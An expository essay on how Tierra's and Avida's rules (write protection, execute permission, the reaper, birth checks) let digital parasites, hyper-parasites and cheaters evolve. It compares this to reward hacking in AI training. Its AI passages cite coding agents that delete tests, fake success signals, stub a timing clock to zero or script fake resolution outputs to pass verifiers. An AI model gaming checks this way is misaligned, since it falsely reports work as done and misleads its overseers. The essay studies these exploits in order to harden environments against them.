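# How the designers of Tierra and Avida changed the rules to suppress or permit parasites

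## Self-copying programs, parasites and the rules of their world

Tierra is a computer simulation of evolution that the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote at the University of Delaware and first ran on the night of January 3, 1990. It holds a population of short programs that only copy themselves. The copies contain occasional errors, memory is limited, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Its programs also copy themselves, mutate and compete, and by 2013 Avida was the most widely used system for studying digital evolution.

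Programs that lacked part of the code they needed, and ran their neighbours' code instead, typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a Tierra run. Ray called them parasites. Whether such programs can arise, and how well they do, depends on rules that the designer chooses: which program may run which code, how the system divides processor time, and what has to happen before a copy counts as born. The designers of Tierra and Avida chose different rules, and made some of them in response to behaviour they had already seen. People who train AI agents by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, now face a related problem when agents find ways to score without doing the work. For each rule, we examine whether it ended the exploitation, moved it elsewhere, or had some other purpose.

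### How a digital organism copies itself

A digital organism is a program that copies itself inside a simulated computer and is subject to mutation and competition. The simulation is partly a safety measure. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, pointed out that self-copying code for a real machine might evolve into viruses that would be hard to eradicate, whereas inside a simulated machine the organisms are only data. He also thought real machine code was too brittle to evolve, because almost any random change breaks the program, so he designed a small language of 32 instructions instead.

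All organisms in Tierra share one block of memory, the soup, which had room for 60,000 instructions in most of the early runs. An organism is a stretch of instructions in the soup and its own simulated processor. The processor has a few registers, each holding one number, and an instruction pointer, which marks the next instruction to execute. After executing an instruction, the processor moves the pointer forward one position and repeats the process, unless the instruction made the pointer jump.

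In most machine languages, a jump contains the exact numerical address of its target. Ray borrowed a different method from molecular biology, where two proteins meet because their surfaces fit together. A jump in Tierra comes with a template, a short pattern made from two kinds of no-operation instruction, 0 and 1, which do nothing when executed. If the template is 0001, the system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complement, 1110, and puts the pointer at the end of it. The search stops at a set distance, generally 200 to 400 instructions. The match can be in memory owned by another program, so a jump can lead one program to execute another's code.

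Ray wrote the first organism by hand, as a test program for debugging the simulator. This self-copying ancestor is 80 instructions long, and 48 of those are no-operations that serve as templates.

1. It finds its own beginning by searching backwards for the template 1111, and its end by a similar search for 1110.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its size, and requests a free block of memory of that size for its offspring.
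3. It calls its copy procedure, a separate piece of its code under the template 1100, which copies the whole program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It executes an instruction called DIVIDE. The parent loses the right to write in the new block, and the offspring gets an instruction pointer and begins to run.

The parent then requests another block and repeats the process without measuring itself again. It executes 839 instructions to make the first copy and 813 to make each later one.

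During copying, three registers hold the address to read from, the address to write to and the number of instructions left to copy. The copy procedure uses whatever values are in these registers, so it will copy a different program just as well if given that program's address and size. Both main forms of exploitation in Tierra depend on this.

Copying also introduces mutations. Ray generally set the error rate at one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 31 offspring of an 80-instruction program contains an error. A slower background process flips bits anywhere in the soup.

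### Using code and taking processor time

Memory and processor time are scarce in this world. Memory corresponds to living space. The descendants of a single ancestor fill the soup to its 80 percent limit after some 400,000 instructions, when there are about 375 organisms. From then on, a part of the system called the reaper kills organisms to make room. Processor time corresponds to energy. Each organism has a simulated processor, but one real computer runs them all, so another part of the system, the slicer, gives each a short turn.

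Code is a different sort of good, because one organism can use it without leaving less for its owner. A Tierran parasite, such as the 45-instruction one that Ray studied most, has no copy procedure. When it calls one, the template search finds a neighbour's, and the parasite runs that code on its own processor, in its own turn. The host goes on copying itself as before. Ray noted that it is harmed only through competition, since the parasite is shorter and copies itself sooner.

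A hyper-parasite deprives a parasite of its processor time. The template search matches the hyper-parasite's copy procedure like any other, so the parasite's pointer enters it, but the code never returns the pointer. Instead, it loads the hyper-parasite's address and size into the parasite's registers, and from then on the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite. *How I created life in a virtual universe* (Ray, 1993), a later essay for general readers, calls the original parasites "informational" and describes this capture of energy, meaning processor time, as much more damaging. Hyper-parasites drove the vulnerable parasites to extinction.

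The vocabulary in this field is not settled. Here, a parasite is an organism that cannot reproduce without another organism's code or processor time. Ray's hyper-parasites are not parasites by that definition, because they can reproduce alone and merely benefit when a parasite comes along. In *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) prefer to call the Tierran code-users "cheaters", and keep "parasite" for a later kind of Avida program that lives inside a host and runs on processor cycles taken from it. "Parasite" can therefore mean a program that runs on its own processor time or one that takes its host's, and a rule aimed at one kind may not affect the other.

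### Worlds without a task

Ray set the organisms in Tierra no task. In most simulations of evolution, as he described them, the simulator scores the candidates and copies the winners, so the programmer's criterion determines what succeeds. In Tierra the organisms' own code does the copying, and success is just the number of copies left behind. In Ray's words, "The creatures invent their own fitness functions through adaptation to their biotic environment." A fitness function is whatever determines which candidates leave more descendants. At the start of a run, it depends on copying efficiently and without errors. Once the soup is full of neighbours, organisms also benefit from using them and from resisting them, though Ray programmed neither behaviour into the system.

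"Exploitation" is therefore an observer's word for a strategy that the rules allow, and the parasite isn't failing at any assigned task. Ray hoped such strategies would appear, and wrote that freely evolving creatures would discover ways to exploit one another that people would never think of.

Thomas Ray set no task for the programs in Tierra, but he did have preferences about how they evolved. He wanted diversity and complexity to keep increasing, and Tierra came to include settings that block some very successful ways of multiplying, such as producing masses of tiny offspring.

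In Avida, experimenters can award extra processor time to organisms that perform a computation, such as adding two numbers, whereas Fortuna and colleagues describe rapid self-copying as the only selective pressure in Tierra. An Avida organism that collected the bonus without doing the addition would therefore be cheating in a sense that no Tierran parasite is.

Ray applied Cariani's theory of emergence to Tierra. He also quoted Cariani's warning that devices which develop their own criteria of success would be of little use for human purposes, because their criteria might diverge from ours. This divergence is the central problem in reinforcement learning, where the designer has a task in mind but can only write down an approximation of it.

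*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as when a policy (the trained program that chooses an agent's actions) earns high reward without completing the intended task. For example, a coding agent rewarded based on software tests may delete the tests or exit early with a signal that indicates success.

Environment hardening means changing a training environment or its scoring so that known exploits no longer earn reward. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses "hardening" to mean patching a verifier, the set of test scripts that assigns the reward, to remove ways of earning full reward without satisfying the instruction.

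### Permissions, prices and validity checks

Three kinds of rules affect exploitation, and the manual for a late version of Tierra lists settings for all of them.

Tierra sets read, write and execute permissions for three classes of memory: an organism's own, other organisms' and free memory (Ray, 1998, *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator*). In each class's setting, 1 forbids execution, 2 forbids writing and 4 forbids reading, and adding the numbers combines the restrictions. The standard setting for other organisms' memory is 2, so an organism can read and run its neighbour's code but cannot overwrite it. A setting of 3 would also forbid running it, and a parasite could then no longer use another organism's copy procedure. Avida instead gives every organism a private memory.

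The rules for sharing processor time and killing organisms affect which programs spread. If every organism gets turns of equal length, a program half as long as its neighbour has about half as much to copy and reproduces about twice as often. This favours any program that sheds code, including parasites. The advantage disappears if turns are proportional to length. Tierra controls this with an exponent applied to the organism's size, with 1 as the neutral value. Organisms whose instructions fail also move up the reaper's queue, so they tend to be killed sooner.

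When an organism executes DIVIDE, the system can run validity checks on the result and reject the birth. Under the manual's sample settings, division fails if the offspring would be shorter than 12 instructions.

These kinds of rule affect an exploiter differently. A permission rule makes the act fail. A rule that changes the act's benefit leaves it possible, so the strategy can return when circumstances make it worthwhile again. A validity check lets the organism do everything it did before but rejects the product unless it meets the letter of the check. These categories can overlap. Tierra also refuses any request for a memory block more than three times the organism's own size, which could count as a permission rule over free memory or as a check on the way to a birth.

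The same categories apply to AI training. Zhong and colleagues describe a test that rewards fast code and measures the time with an ordinary clock function, which an agent can replace with one that always returns zero. The designer could move the clock to a separate process that the agent cannot modify (a permission), or verify that the clock is intact before accepting the result (a validity check). The designer could instead leave the clock alone and deduct reward whenever a monitor flags a suspicious solution (a penalty). Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, object to such penalties because the flaw in the verifier remains, and any exploit the monitor misses still earns full reward.

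### Patches and displacement

A patch is a rule change that answers an exploit someone has already seen, so a rule set in advance is not a patch, even if it blocks the same behaviour. Tierra had write protection when Ray published his first results, and he justified it by pointing to other people's simulations, where programs demolished one another on contact. The minimum size for offspring looks more like a patch. Ray explains in the manual that without a lower limit some mutants tend to "spawn large numbers of very small cells", which suggests he had seen this happen.

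In AI training, the line between prevention and repair is harder to draw. Lu and colleagues contrast hardening an environment before training with repairing it during training, and argue that hardening it beforehand misses exploits that appear only as the agent improves. But Zhong and colleagues harden their verifiers by having one language model attack them and another fix each hole the first finds. These fixes are patches, even though the agent that will train in the environment has not yet exploited anything.

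The distinction matters because only a rule that closes an existing exploit can displace it. Showing displacement requires an exploit that a rule has closed, a new exploit that works by another route, and evidence that the new one arose because the old one was closed, which is the hardest of the three to establish.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a rule change caused what followed it. In Tierra, hosts evolved resistance to parasites, parasites evolved ways round the resistance, and hyper-parasites followed, all without Ray changing a rule. If he had changed one halfway through, whatever came next would have looked like a response to it. The same mistake is possible in AI training. When Lu and colleagues trained a coding agent with no defence against reward hacking, the hacking stayed low for about 50 training steps and rose sharply around step 72. Someone who had fixed an unrelated flaw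 at step 60 might well have concluded that the fix caused the rise.

The new exploit may also have been available before the patch. Zhong and colleagues write that each patch reveals the next exploit, but they also found that many exploitable tasks had several distinct exploits from the start. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing fake software packages, by launching a dummy process, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer. Verifying that the reporting program is real doesn't block the other exploits. If agents turned to those only after the easier exploit stopped working, the patch displaced the cheating, even though the other exploits already existed. If agents were already using them at the same rate, the patch merely failed to cover them.

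Better evidence would be a mechanism, such as a new exploit that works only because of the new rule, or a comparison with runs that lack the rule. Tierra is unusually well suited to such comparisons because a run with the same random seed and settings repeats exactly, so an experimenter can change only one rule. A single pair of runs would still prove little, since the two runs diverge as soon as the rule first takes effect. Showing that the rule mattered would take many pairs, with the new exploit appearing mainly in the runs that have the rule.

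## Write protection: from the collapse of Core World to Tierra

### Programs that could write anywhere

Thomas Ray gave Tierra write protection because earlier systems had let programs write over one another. The best known of these was Core War, a computer game A. K. Dewdney popularized in 1984. Two or more programs run in one simulated memory, the core, and a program wins when all its opponents' processes have stopped. Players write the programs in Redcode, a simplified assembly language, and do not intervene once the game begins.

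In Redcode, a process dies when its pointer reaches a DAT instruction, which only holds data. A program can kill an opponent by writing a DAT in the path of the opponent's pointer, and nothing prevents this, since no program owns any part of the core. A program can be as short as one MOV instruction that copies itself to the next address. The pointer then moves on to the copy, which does the same, so the program crawls through the core and overwrites whatever is in its way. The most successful programs copied themselves because, as Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida*, the other copies survived when an opponent destroyed one.

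Copies in Core War were exact, so nothing could evolve. Steen Rasmussen, a Danish physicist working at Los Alamos, changed that by making the copy instruction, MOV, unreliable. Later writers call his system Core World, but Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) called it VENUS in *Core-Evolution*. Each time MOV ran, the instruction it copied had a set chance of changing into any of the ten in the language, with random operands. Operands are the numbers that tell an instruction which addresses to act on, so a mutated MOV might copy the wrong thing or put it in the wrong place.

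VENUS had two rules that Core War lacked. One rationed computing by giving every address a small store of resources, which grew by a fixed amount at each update up to a maximum. An instruction ran only if the addresses around it together had enough resources for one execution. Rasmussen's group called a well-supplied core a jungle and a poorly supplied one a desert.

The other rule allowed an instruction to read or change only addresses within a set distance of itself, called the operation radius. This protected programs that were far apart from each other, but not close neighbours, which were the most likely to be hit by a stray copy.

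### Why the self-copiers died out

Some runs of VENUS began with a hand-written program of eight instructions that copied itself in a cycle of 18 updates, but its descendants did not last. According to Ofria and Wilke, the programs seemed to evolve at first, but soon began copying code into each other until none could reproduce properly. Adami's *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes a faster collapse, in which fragile programs inevitably overwrote their neighbours while trying to copy themselves, and whole populations died.

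The original paper attributes the collapse to mutation, whereas later accounts attribute it to overwriting. Rasmussen and colleagues found that programs designed by people, including some written for Core War, were too brittle to survive the noise in VENUS, and that the noise level determined how long they lasted. The eight-instruction program produced a varying number of working copying loops before some mutation made it collapse.

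Mutation and open memory may both have contributed to the collapse. A copying error could change the operands of the MOV in a program's copying loop. The loop would still run, but it would write to the wrong address, which might be inside a neighbour's loop. The neighbour would then stop working properly, although its own copying was free of errors. Rasmussen's group saw copying loops that multiplied different instructions after mutating, and loops that disappeared because an instruction inside them had altered some other address. If this happened, mutation started the damage and the open memory spread it. Neither Adami nor Ofria and Wilke say how much each contributed.

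The accounts also disagree about whether the experiment failed. Adami says it did, as do Ofria and Wilke, because the self-copying programs died out. But Rasmussen's group cared little whether their eight-instruction program survived. They used it to make the random core less uniform, and believed that a core with a biased mix of instructions would have worked as well. They wanted to see whether organised structures would form without a path laid down in advance, and some did. In a jungle with an operation radius of 100 and one self-copying program at the start, they often found stationary clusters of 20 to 100 instructions after about ten thousand updates. The clusters, which the group called "organisms" (in quotation marks), were quite robust and consisted mainly of SPL, an instruction that splits one pointer into two.

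Stability was not hard to achieve in VENUS, however. In one run with a radius of 2,000, 212 of the 220 pointers that the system allowed each ended up on an instruction that jumped back to itself, and executed it over and over. The group described this core as very stable too.

Ray complained to the journalist Steven Levy that in systems like VENUS "there's no individuality" (Levy, 1992, *Artificial life*). By Ray's account, Rasmussen was studying the origin of life and hoped that self-copying would emerge spontaneously, whereas Ray meant to start with a self-copying program and see whether evolution made its descendants more complex. For that, the self-copying programs had to survive and have clear boundaries between them.

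### Who may write where in Tierra

In Tierra, an organism has exclusive write access to at most two blocks of memory. The first is the block it occupies at birth, which Ray called the mother cell. The second is the daughter cell, which it can obtain with the MAL (memory allocation) instruction and where it writes its offspring. At division, write access to the daughter cell passes from parent to offspring, and each may then request a new block. A parent therefore cannot alter its offspring after birth, and it can prepare only one at a time.

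Other organisms can read and run the code in either block, but they cannot change it. Ray compared this protection to the semi-permeable membrane of a cell, which encloses the cell and preserves its chemistry while letting some substances through. Tierra's membrane is just a record of which addresses belong to which organism. In the Tierra manual, Ray, Hart and colleagues describe the file of memory-allocation code as the stuff that "cell membranes" are made of.

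Ray thought digital organisms needed a membrane because structures in earlier simulations had none. In cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by the same local rule, moving patterns could pass through one another. Ray also cited simulations like Core War, including Rasmussen's. Ofria and Wilke write that with a membrane, a stray copy command can no longer kill another organism.

The membrane keeps out other organisms but not background mutations, which generally flip one bit for every 10,000 instructions the system executes. Its protection also ends when the reaper kills the organism. The code stays in place, but the memory becomes free, and the next organism to receive that space can write over it. The manual's sample settings leave free memory unprotected, so any organism may write there without requesting the space first, and doing so harms no living organism.

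Each of the three permissions controls a different kind of contact between organisms, and write protection stops them from overwriting each other's code. If Ray had left writing open, one wrong address in a register would have been enough for an organism to copy itself over its neighbour. Some mutants would probably have profited from this, because an organism that replaces its neighbour's code with its own gains space without having to request any. If the neighbour's pointer then runs the new code, the first organism gains processor time as well.

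Read access lets an organism copy another's code. Blocking it would not have stopped parasites, which read only their own code when they copy themselves. But it should have stopped hyper-parasites from gaining anything, because they make the parasite's processor read and copy their own code instead.

Parasites depend on the third permission, execution, which Ray did not restrict. A parasite reads from its own block and writes to its own daughter cell, so it never needs to write to another organism's memory.

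Tierra's self-copiers survived where Core World's had died out, but this doesn't prove that write protection was the reason, since Ray also replaced the language. Redcode has ten kinds of instruction. Most take one or two operands, each made up of one of four addressing modes and a whole number. Ray counted every combination as a separate instruction, which gave about 10<sup>11</sup>. Tierra's less brittle language has only 32, because none of them takes a numeric operand. If brittleness killed the programs in Core World, as Rasmussen's group believed, the new language might have been enough to keep Tierra's alive without write protection.

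One could test this by switching off write protection in Tierra. The language would stay the same, so if the self-copiers still died out, open memory would be the cause. If they survived, write protection would be less important than Ray's explanation suggests.

### The order of events

The dates suggest that Ray added write protection before he saw Tierra's organisms exploit each other, rather than as a patch in response.

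Rasmussen's group wrote their paper for a conference in May 1989. That October, Ray visited the artificial life researchers at Los Alamos and the Santa Fe Institute, where he met Rasmussen. By Ray's account, Rasmussen was the only one there with full faith in Ray's plan. The others, including Christopher Langton, Doyne Farmer and Stephanie Forrest, warned that machine code was too brittle and that random mutations would produce only junk. Ray took the warning seriously but wasn't fully convinced, because the same argument seemed to apply to genes. Living things evolve even though most mutations that affect them are harmful.

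Langton and Farmer also advised Ray on safety. He had planned to let his organisms compete in the real memory of an isolated personal computer, with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. Someone might still have moved them to another machine through carelessness or sabotage, and less than a year earlier the Internet Worm, a self-copying program, had spread through computer networks. According to Levy, Langton and Farmer suggested that Ray instead simulate an imaginary computer whose machine language would not work anywhere else. This safeguard did not restrict what the organisms did to each other inside the simulation, so it had no bearing on parasites.

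Ray began writing Tierra when he got home, and the programming took about two months. He expected to spend years improving the first version's simulated computer and writing better organisms for it. On the night of January 3, 1990, his test organism ran freely for the first time, and parasites evolved that same night. Ray wrote that his research turned at once from design to observation.

Ofria and Wilke give later dates, 1990 for Core World and 1991 for Tierra, the first successful experiment. The main papers on the two systems appeared in those years, and Core World came first by either dating.

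Ray's published explanation of write protection dates from 1991, more than a year after the first run, so he could in principle have described a later addition as part of the original plan. The manual lists an earlier manuscript, "thoughts", which records the thinking that led to Tierra. According to the manual, Ray wrote it before the program ran, edited it slightly after the first run, and last changed it on February 2, 1990. A passage about write protection in that manuscript would show that Ray had settled on the rule within a month of the first run, but not necessarily before it, since he could have added the passage while editing.

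The better evidence is that write protection does nothing to stop parasites, which thrived in Tierra despite it. To keep them out, Ray would have had to restrict programs from executing each other's code.

It is harder to tell whether Ray left execution open so that parasites could evolve. In the 1991 paper, he wrote that the operating system and the instruction set determine which relationships between organisms are possible, and he listed parasite and host among them, but by then he had been watching parasites for months. He told Levy that he had wanted such an outcome in his wildest dreams, but had not written the first organism with the idea that it would produce all this.

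## How parasites evolved in Tierra despite write protection

### One flipped bit

A single flipped bit can produce the parasite that Ray studied most. The ancestor finds its end by searching for the template 1110, and its copy procedure, in the middle of the program, has the template 1100. The third digit of 1100 is instruction 42, a no-operation 0. A mutation that flips this instruction's lowest bit turns it into a no-operation 1 and changes the template to 1110, so the program then has a second end mark halfway along.

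An organism born with this error finds the middle mark first and calculates its size as 45 instead of 80. It requests memory for an offspring of 45 instructions and copies its own instructions 0 to 44 there. The offspring can measure itself, request memory, call a copy procedure and divide, but it has no copy procedure of its own. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray names each organism by its length and a three-letter code for its order of appearance, so this offspring, the first organism of length 45, is 0045aaa.

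Its parent should also need a neighbour's copy procedure. The parent still has one of its own, but that procedure is no longer marked by the template that the parent's call requires.

Most errors in a template have other effects. Each instruction consists of five bits, and flipping any one of four turns a no-operation into another kind of instruction. Only flipping the fifth turns a 0 into a 1. But a full soup produces about 900 births per million instructions executed, and at Ray's usual mutation rates this particular bit should flip in some organism about once every three to five million instructions. In a May 1995 run that began with a single ancestor, logged in the manual by Ray and colleagues, the parasite 0045aaa had 14 adult members soon after the first four million instructions.

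0045aaa cannot reproduce on its own because it does not contain the template 1100 that it searches for. A soup full of ancestors, however, has about one organism per 160 instructions, so a search of 200 to 400 instructions in both directions passes two to five organisms. The parasite's instruction pointer jumps to the nearest copy procedure and starts to execute it.

The manual also reproduces a debugger display of 0045aaa partway through a copy. The parasite occupies the 45 addresses that start at 12595. Its pointer is at 12572, 23 places before its own first instruction and inside another organism's code. Its registers show that it is reading from 12632, in its own block, and writing to 30236, in a daughter cell that it requested at 30199. Seven instructions remain to copy. When the procedure finishes, a stored return address, 12628, will bring the pointer back into the parasite's own code.

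Both addresses belong to the parasite, so write protection does not stop it. Under the manual's sample settings, a parasite can also run the code that a dead organism leaves behind.

### Resistant hosts and the parasites that got past them

Some organisms with 79 instructions resisted the parasite 0045aaa. Ray tested one of them, 0079aab, by placing a single parasite between two of these hosts. The parasite reproduced a little, then died out. When he used the ancestor as the host instead, host and parasite persisted together indefinitely. In soups that evolved freely, organisms of size 79 sometimes dominated for long periods, during which new parasites kept appearing but failed to spread.

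A series of pictures in Ray's *immunity* (1996) shows how resistant hosts take over. At first, ordinary hosts fill the soup and parasites are rare. Parasites then become very common, ordinary hosts become scarce, and a few resistant hosts appear. These multiply and confine the parasites to the top of memory. In the last picture, the resistant hosts dominate the soup and the parasites are nearly extinct. Ray adds that parasites generally return after a time.

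Ray did not explain in his first papers how the resistance worked, but in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (1994) he wrote that parasites could get round it by measuring themselves again before each copy. Like the ancestor, 0045aaa measures itself only once. If measuring again defeats the resistance, the resistant host's code probably left wrong values in the parasite's registers or failed to preserve the right ones.

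One parasite that could invade 0079aab was 0051aao, a direct descendant of 0045aaa. It has seven instructions of unknown origin in place of instruction 39, which brings its length to 51. In Ray's tests, it and 0079aab settled into a stable cycle. He also tested the 14 parasites of length 51 that had appeared earlier, and none could invade.

Flipping bits cannot insert seven instructions into a program, so some other process must have caused this change. Ray found that parasites copy sloppily and move pieces of code between organisms, which rearranges their genomes. He had not worked out the mechanism, but suspected that parasites fail to distinguish the code of living organisms from that of dead or unfinished ones. According to his later essay, he discovered this mixing when he switched off mutation to stop evolution and the organisms evolved anyway. The insertion in 0051aao may have come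 from the same process, in which case the parasites' faulty copying helped them overcome the hosts' resistance.

### How a host captures a parasite's processor

Resistance only stopped parasites from reproducing, but other hosts evolved code that made parasites reproduce the host instead. Ray's example of such a hyper-parasite, 0080gai, is as long as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions.

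The first difference is in how the copy procedure ends. The ancestor's procedure returns the pointer to the place that called it, while 0080gai's jumps straight to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop, which requests memory, calls the copy procedure and divides. If a parasite made the call, its pointer is now in the hyper-parasite's loop, and no instruction sends it back.

The second change makes 0080gai measure itself again after every reproduction, which puts its own address and size into the registers of whichever processor is running the code.

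Together these changes let the parasite reproduce once. It calls the copy procedure with its own address and size in its registers, so the first copy is a normal parasite, which gets its own processor at division. The parent's pointer then passes through the measuring code, and from then on the parent's processor requests blocks of 80 instructions and fills them with copies of 0080gai.

Write protection does not prevent this capture either, because the parasite's processor writes only to blocks that it requested itself.

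Judging by the ancestor's instruction counts, a program that used this defence, measuring itself every time, would take only about 3 percent longer per copy. It would also gain the processor time of any parasite that called it. Hyper-parasites can reproduce alone, so they did not decline after driving the parasites to extinction.

### Social forms and cheaters

With the parasites gone, the hyper-parasites evolved into shorter forms of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Ray called them social. One of them, 0061acg, returns to its measuring code by jumping to a template that it carries at its end rather than at its beginning. This works only when a similar organism lies just before it in memory, so that the jump lands in that neighbour's tail and the instruction pointer runs off the neighbour's end into the first instruction of 0061acg.

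Ray and colleagues describe a second social mechanism in the organism 0061aab, which searches for a pattern that its own tail does not contain. When two of these organisms touch, the tail template of one and the head template of the next together form the pattern. This mechanism works only if the two are exactly adjacent, whereas the jumping method, which prevailed, tolerates a gap.

Ray attributes the change to selection for smaller size. The social forms are 24 percent shorter than the ancestor, partly because they cut their templates from four digits to three. Three digits allow only eight templates, so one template has to serve several purposes. The social forms make up for some of the resulting confusion by catching one another's jumps.

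Hyper-parasites had left a genetically uniform population, and Ray also argues that organisms surrounded by relatives gain by helping them, as ants and bees do. But the help described here seems to take nothing from the helper, because another organism's instruction pointer passes through a few instructions in the helper's tail on the other organism's processor time. Uniformity may have mattered simply because a neighbour of the same type is likely to have the right template in the right place.

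These social forms count as parasites under the definition used here because none can reproduce without another's code, although the dependence is mutual. Ray made a simpler case by hand. He cut the ancestor into two overlapping programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, that could reproduce together but not alone. He did not know whether such pairs ever evolved without his help.

Passing the pointer between neighbours allowed a new kind of exploitation. A cheater of 27 instructions, 0027aab, sits between two social organisms and catches the pointer as it passes from one to the other. According to Ray's 1991 flow chart, the cheater's code loads its own address and size into the registers. It then sends the pointer to a point in the social organism after the measuring code, so the values aren't overwritten. The social organism's processor then copies the cheater.

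The cheater replaces the address and size in a social organism's registers, as hyper-parasites had done to parasites. This exploits a weakness that the ancestor did not have, because the ancestor's pointer never leaves its own code in normal operation.

### How much evidence there is for this succession

The manual by Ray and colleagues reports that only one run, of a billion instructions, had been analyzed in enough detail to reconstruct the arms race, and it lists that run's main organisms in order. The resistant host 0079aab dominated early on. A program of 69 instructions, 0069aaa, then appeared, having lost at least ten instructions in one genetic change. A similar host, 0069aab, coexisted for a time with a 31-instruction parasite, until the first hyper-parasite, 0070aaw, multiplied and, with its relatives, eliminated the parasites. The social forms followed, and finally the cheater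 0027aab. These stages match the published account, but two of the organisms Ray chose as examples, 0051aao and 0080gai, are not on the list.

In an example display in the Tierra manual, 75 million instructions correspond to 188 generations, so a billion would be about 2,500 generations. Ray's laptop executed just over 12 million instructions an hour and would have taken more than three days to run a billion, while the larger computers he used for long runs needed about 17 hours. Parasites appeared on the first night, but the whole succession took longer.

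In a later summary, Ray writes that hosts evolve immunity "in some runs" and "sometimes" go further and become hyper-parasites. He does not say how many runs reached each stage.

Chance can change how a run turns out, even with the same rules and the same ancestor. In one set of runs that differed only in the random seed, Ray found that organisms kept getting shorter until they reached a limit, which was 22 instructions in the most successful run and 27 or 30 in others. Ray used these runs to measure efficiency rather than exploitation.

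Standish (2018), in *Complexity of Networks (reprise)*, used an older version of Tierra to study networks of interaction, and describes both parasitism and hyper-parasitism among the strategies that evolve. The evidence for at least these first two kinds of exploitation therefore does not depend on Ray's own observations. Tierra could record that an organism had used another's code, but not whose. Standish changed the template-matching code so that it logged both organisms in every match. Researchers could use the same logs to check, over many runs, how often one kind of exploitation follows another.

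### Exploitation changed while the rules stayed the same

Ray reports no rule changes during this succession. Write protection was in force throughout, and it did not cause the parasites' decline or prevent the cheaters' rise. Hosts evolved that suppressed the parasites, and cheaters then exploited other programs in a different way.

No rule had closed the earlier exploit, so this was not displacement in the sense used here. But the two exploits are causally linked, because the cheaters' method works only on organisms that pass their pointers through neighbouring memory, and those organisms evolved from the hyper-parasites that had eliminated the parasites. A successful defence can therefore open the way to a new exploit even when no designer has intervened.

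Tierra let organisms execute each other's code, and every stage depended on this rule. Parasites run a host's copy procedure, captured parasites run a hyper-parasite's loop, social organisms run the end of a neighbour's code, and cheaters depend on another organism's instruction pointer entering their own code. Execute protection on other organisms' memory would have blocked all of these.

Later versions of Tierra offered that protection, but users had to change a line in the source code and recompile the program to turn it on. Ray and colleagues explain that each kind of memory protection slows the simulation, and that write protection "is the only one likely to be used". They evidently did not expect most users to want to remove parasites.

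### Host and parasite numbers without evolution

To study how hosts and parasites affect each other's numbers, Ray had to stop both from evolving. Setting the mutation rate to zero was not enough, because parasites' sloppy copying also scrambles genomes, so he required organisms to breed true as well. In the manual's version of this rule, a division fails if the offspring's code differs from the parent's.

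Under settings that favour short programs, the parasite 0045aaa multiplies faster than the ancestor, but only while there are enough ancestors. As the parasites take over the soup, more of them are out of range of any copy procedure. Their calls fail, and the reaper tends to kill organisms whose instructions fail. With fewer parasites, the hosts recover, and the parasites then increase again.

Ray identified this as Lotka–Volterra cycling, named after a standard model of predators and prey. In the model, the number of prey, *H*, changes at the rate *aH − bHP*, and the number of predators, *P*, changes at the rate *cHP − dP*, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants. Predators multiply when prey are plentiful and then reduce the number of prey, so the two populations rise and fall out of step.

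The comparison with Tierra is fairly loose. A predator kills its prey, whereas 0045aaa takes up space that hosts could have used, and the fixed size of the soup limits both populations. Ray does not report fitting the equations to his data. The model does clearly capture the parasites' dependence on hosts, which stops them from taking over completely.

He also ran competitions between hosts of different lengths, without parasites, starting with one organism of each. Hosts of 79 instructions were evenly matched with hosts of 80 or 81, and the populations kept repeating the same small cycle. Against hosts of 82, the cycle became chaotic after about four million instructions, but neither side had an advantage. The 79-instruction hosts had a clear advantage over hosts of 90, and hosts of 93 died out after about six million instructions.

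Hosts that differed slightly in length could generally coexist, while larger differences led to the loss of the longer host. The number of instructions a host had to execute to reproduce also mattered. One host of 89 instructions had to execute about 40 percent more than normal, and it disappeared in under a million instructions.

### Twenty kinds of host, with and without a parasite

Ray then tested how a parasite affects a whole community of hosts. He put together hosts of 20 different lengths and ran the soup for 30 million instructions, after which only the eight shortest kinds were left. He then repeated the run with the same starting community plus the parasite 0045aaa. Ray's *Ecology* (1995) reports that 16 kinds remained this time, 15 of the hosts and the parasite.

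Ray took this as an apparent example of a "keystone" parasite, one that maintains the diversity of a community that would otherwise lose many of its members. The result without the parasite fits his earlier competitions, in which much longer hosts died out. That leaves the question of why the parasite saved seven more kinds.

Parasites may have held back the most successful hosts. A parasite can reproduce only near a copy procedure, so parasites should take up the most space where hosts are most crowded. If the shortest hosts formed the densest groups, they would lose the most space to parasites, and longer hosts would have a better chance of surviving.

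But the parasite may only have delayed the losses. Ray measured time by the number of instructions the whole system executed, including those executed by parasites. Over 30 million instructions, hosts that share the soup with parasites therefore get less processor time than hosts on their own, and probably go through fewer generations. Some of the 15 surviving kinds could have been dying out. A longer run, or a comparison after an equal number of host births, would have helped to decide between these explanations.

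Ray reports only one run with the parasite and one without, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the parasite. With it, 15 kinds of host were still present after 30 million instructions, while without it the number fell to eight, but two runs are too few to tell how much the result varies by chance. A result of 15 would be striking if ten runs without the parasite all ended with seven to nine kinds, but would mean little if they ended with anything from five to 16. The 20 kinds of host do not count as 20 separate tests, because they all shared one soup and the success of one affected the space left for the rest. Researchers later used replicated experiments in Avida to study the effect of parasites on diversity.

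## Tierra's reaper, processor-time rules and limits on births

In Tierra, parasites declined when hosts became scarce, and short hosts usually outlasted much longer ones. Both results depended on the rules for killing organisms and sharing processor time, which were the same for hosts and parasites. Tierra also had limits on births that prevented particular abuses, and an optional permission setting that would have stopped parasites from running their neighbours' code.

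### The reaper's queue

Ray said he included the reaper because, if nothing died, the soup would fill up, no organism could get memory for an offspring, and the system would lock up.

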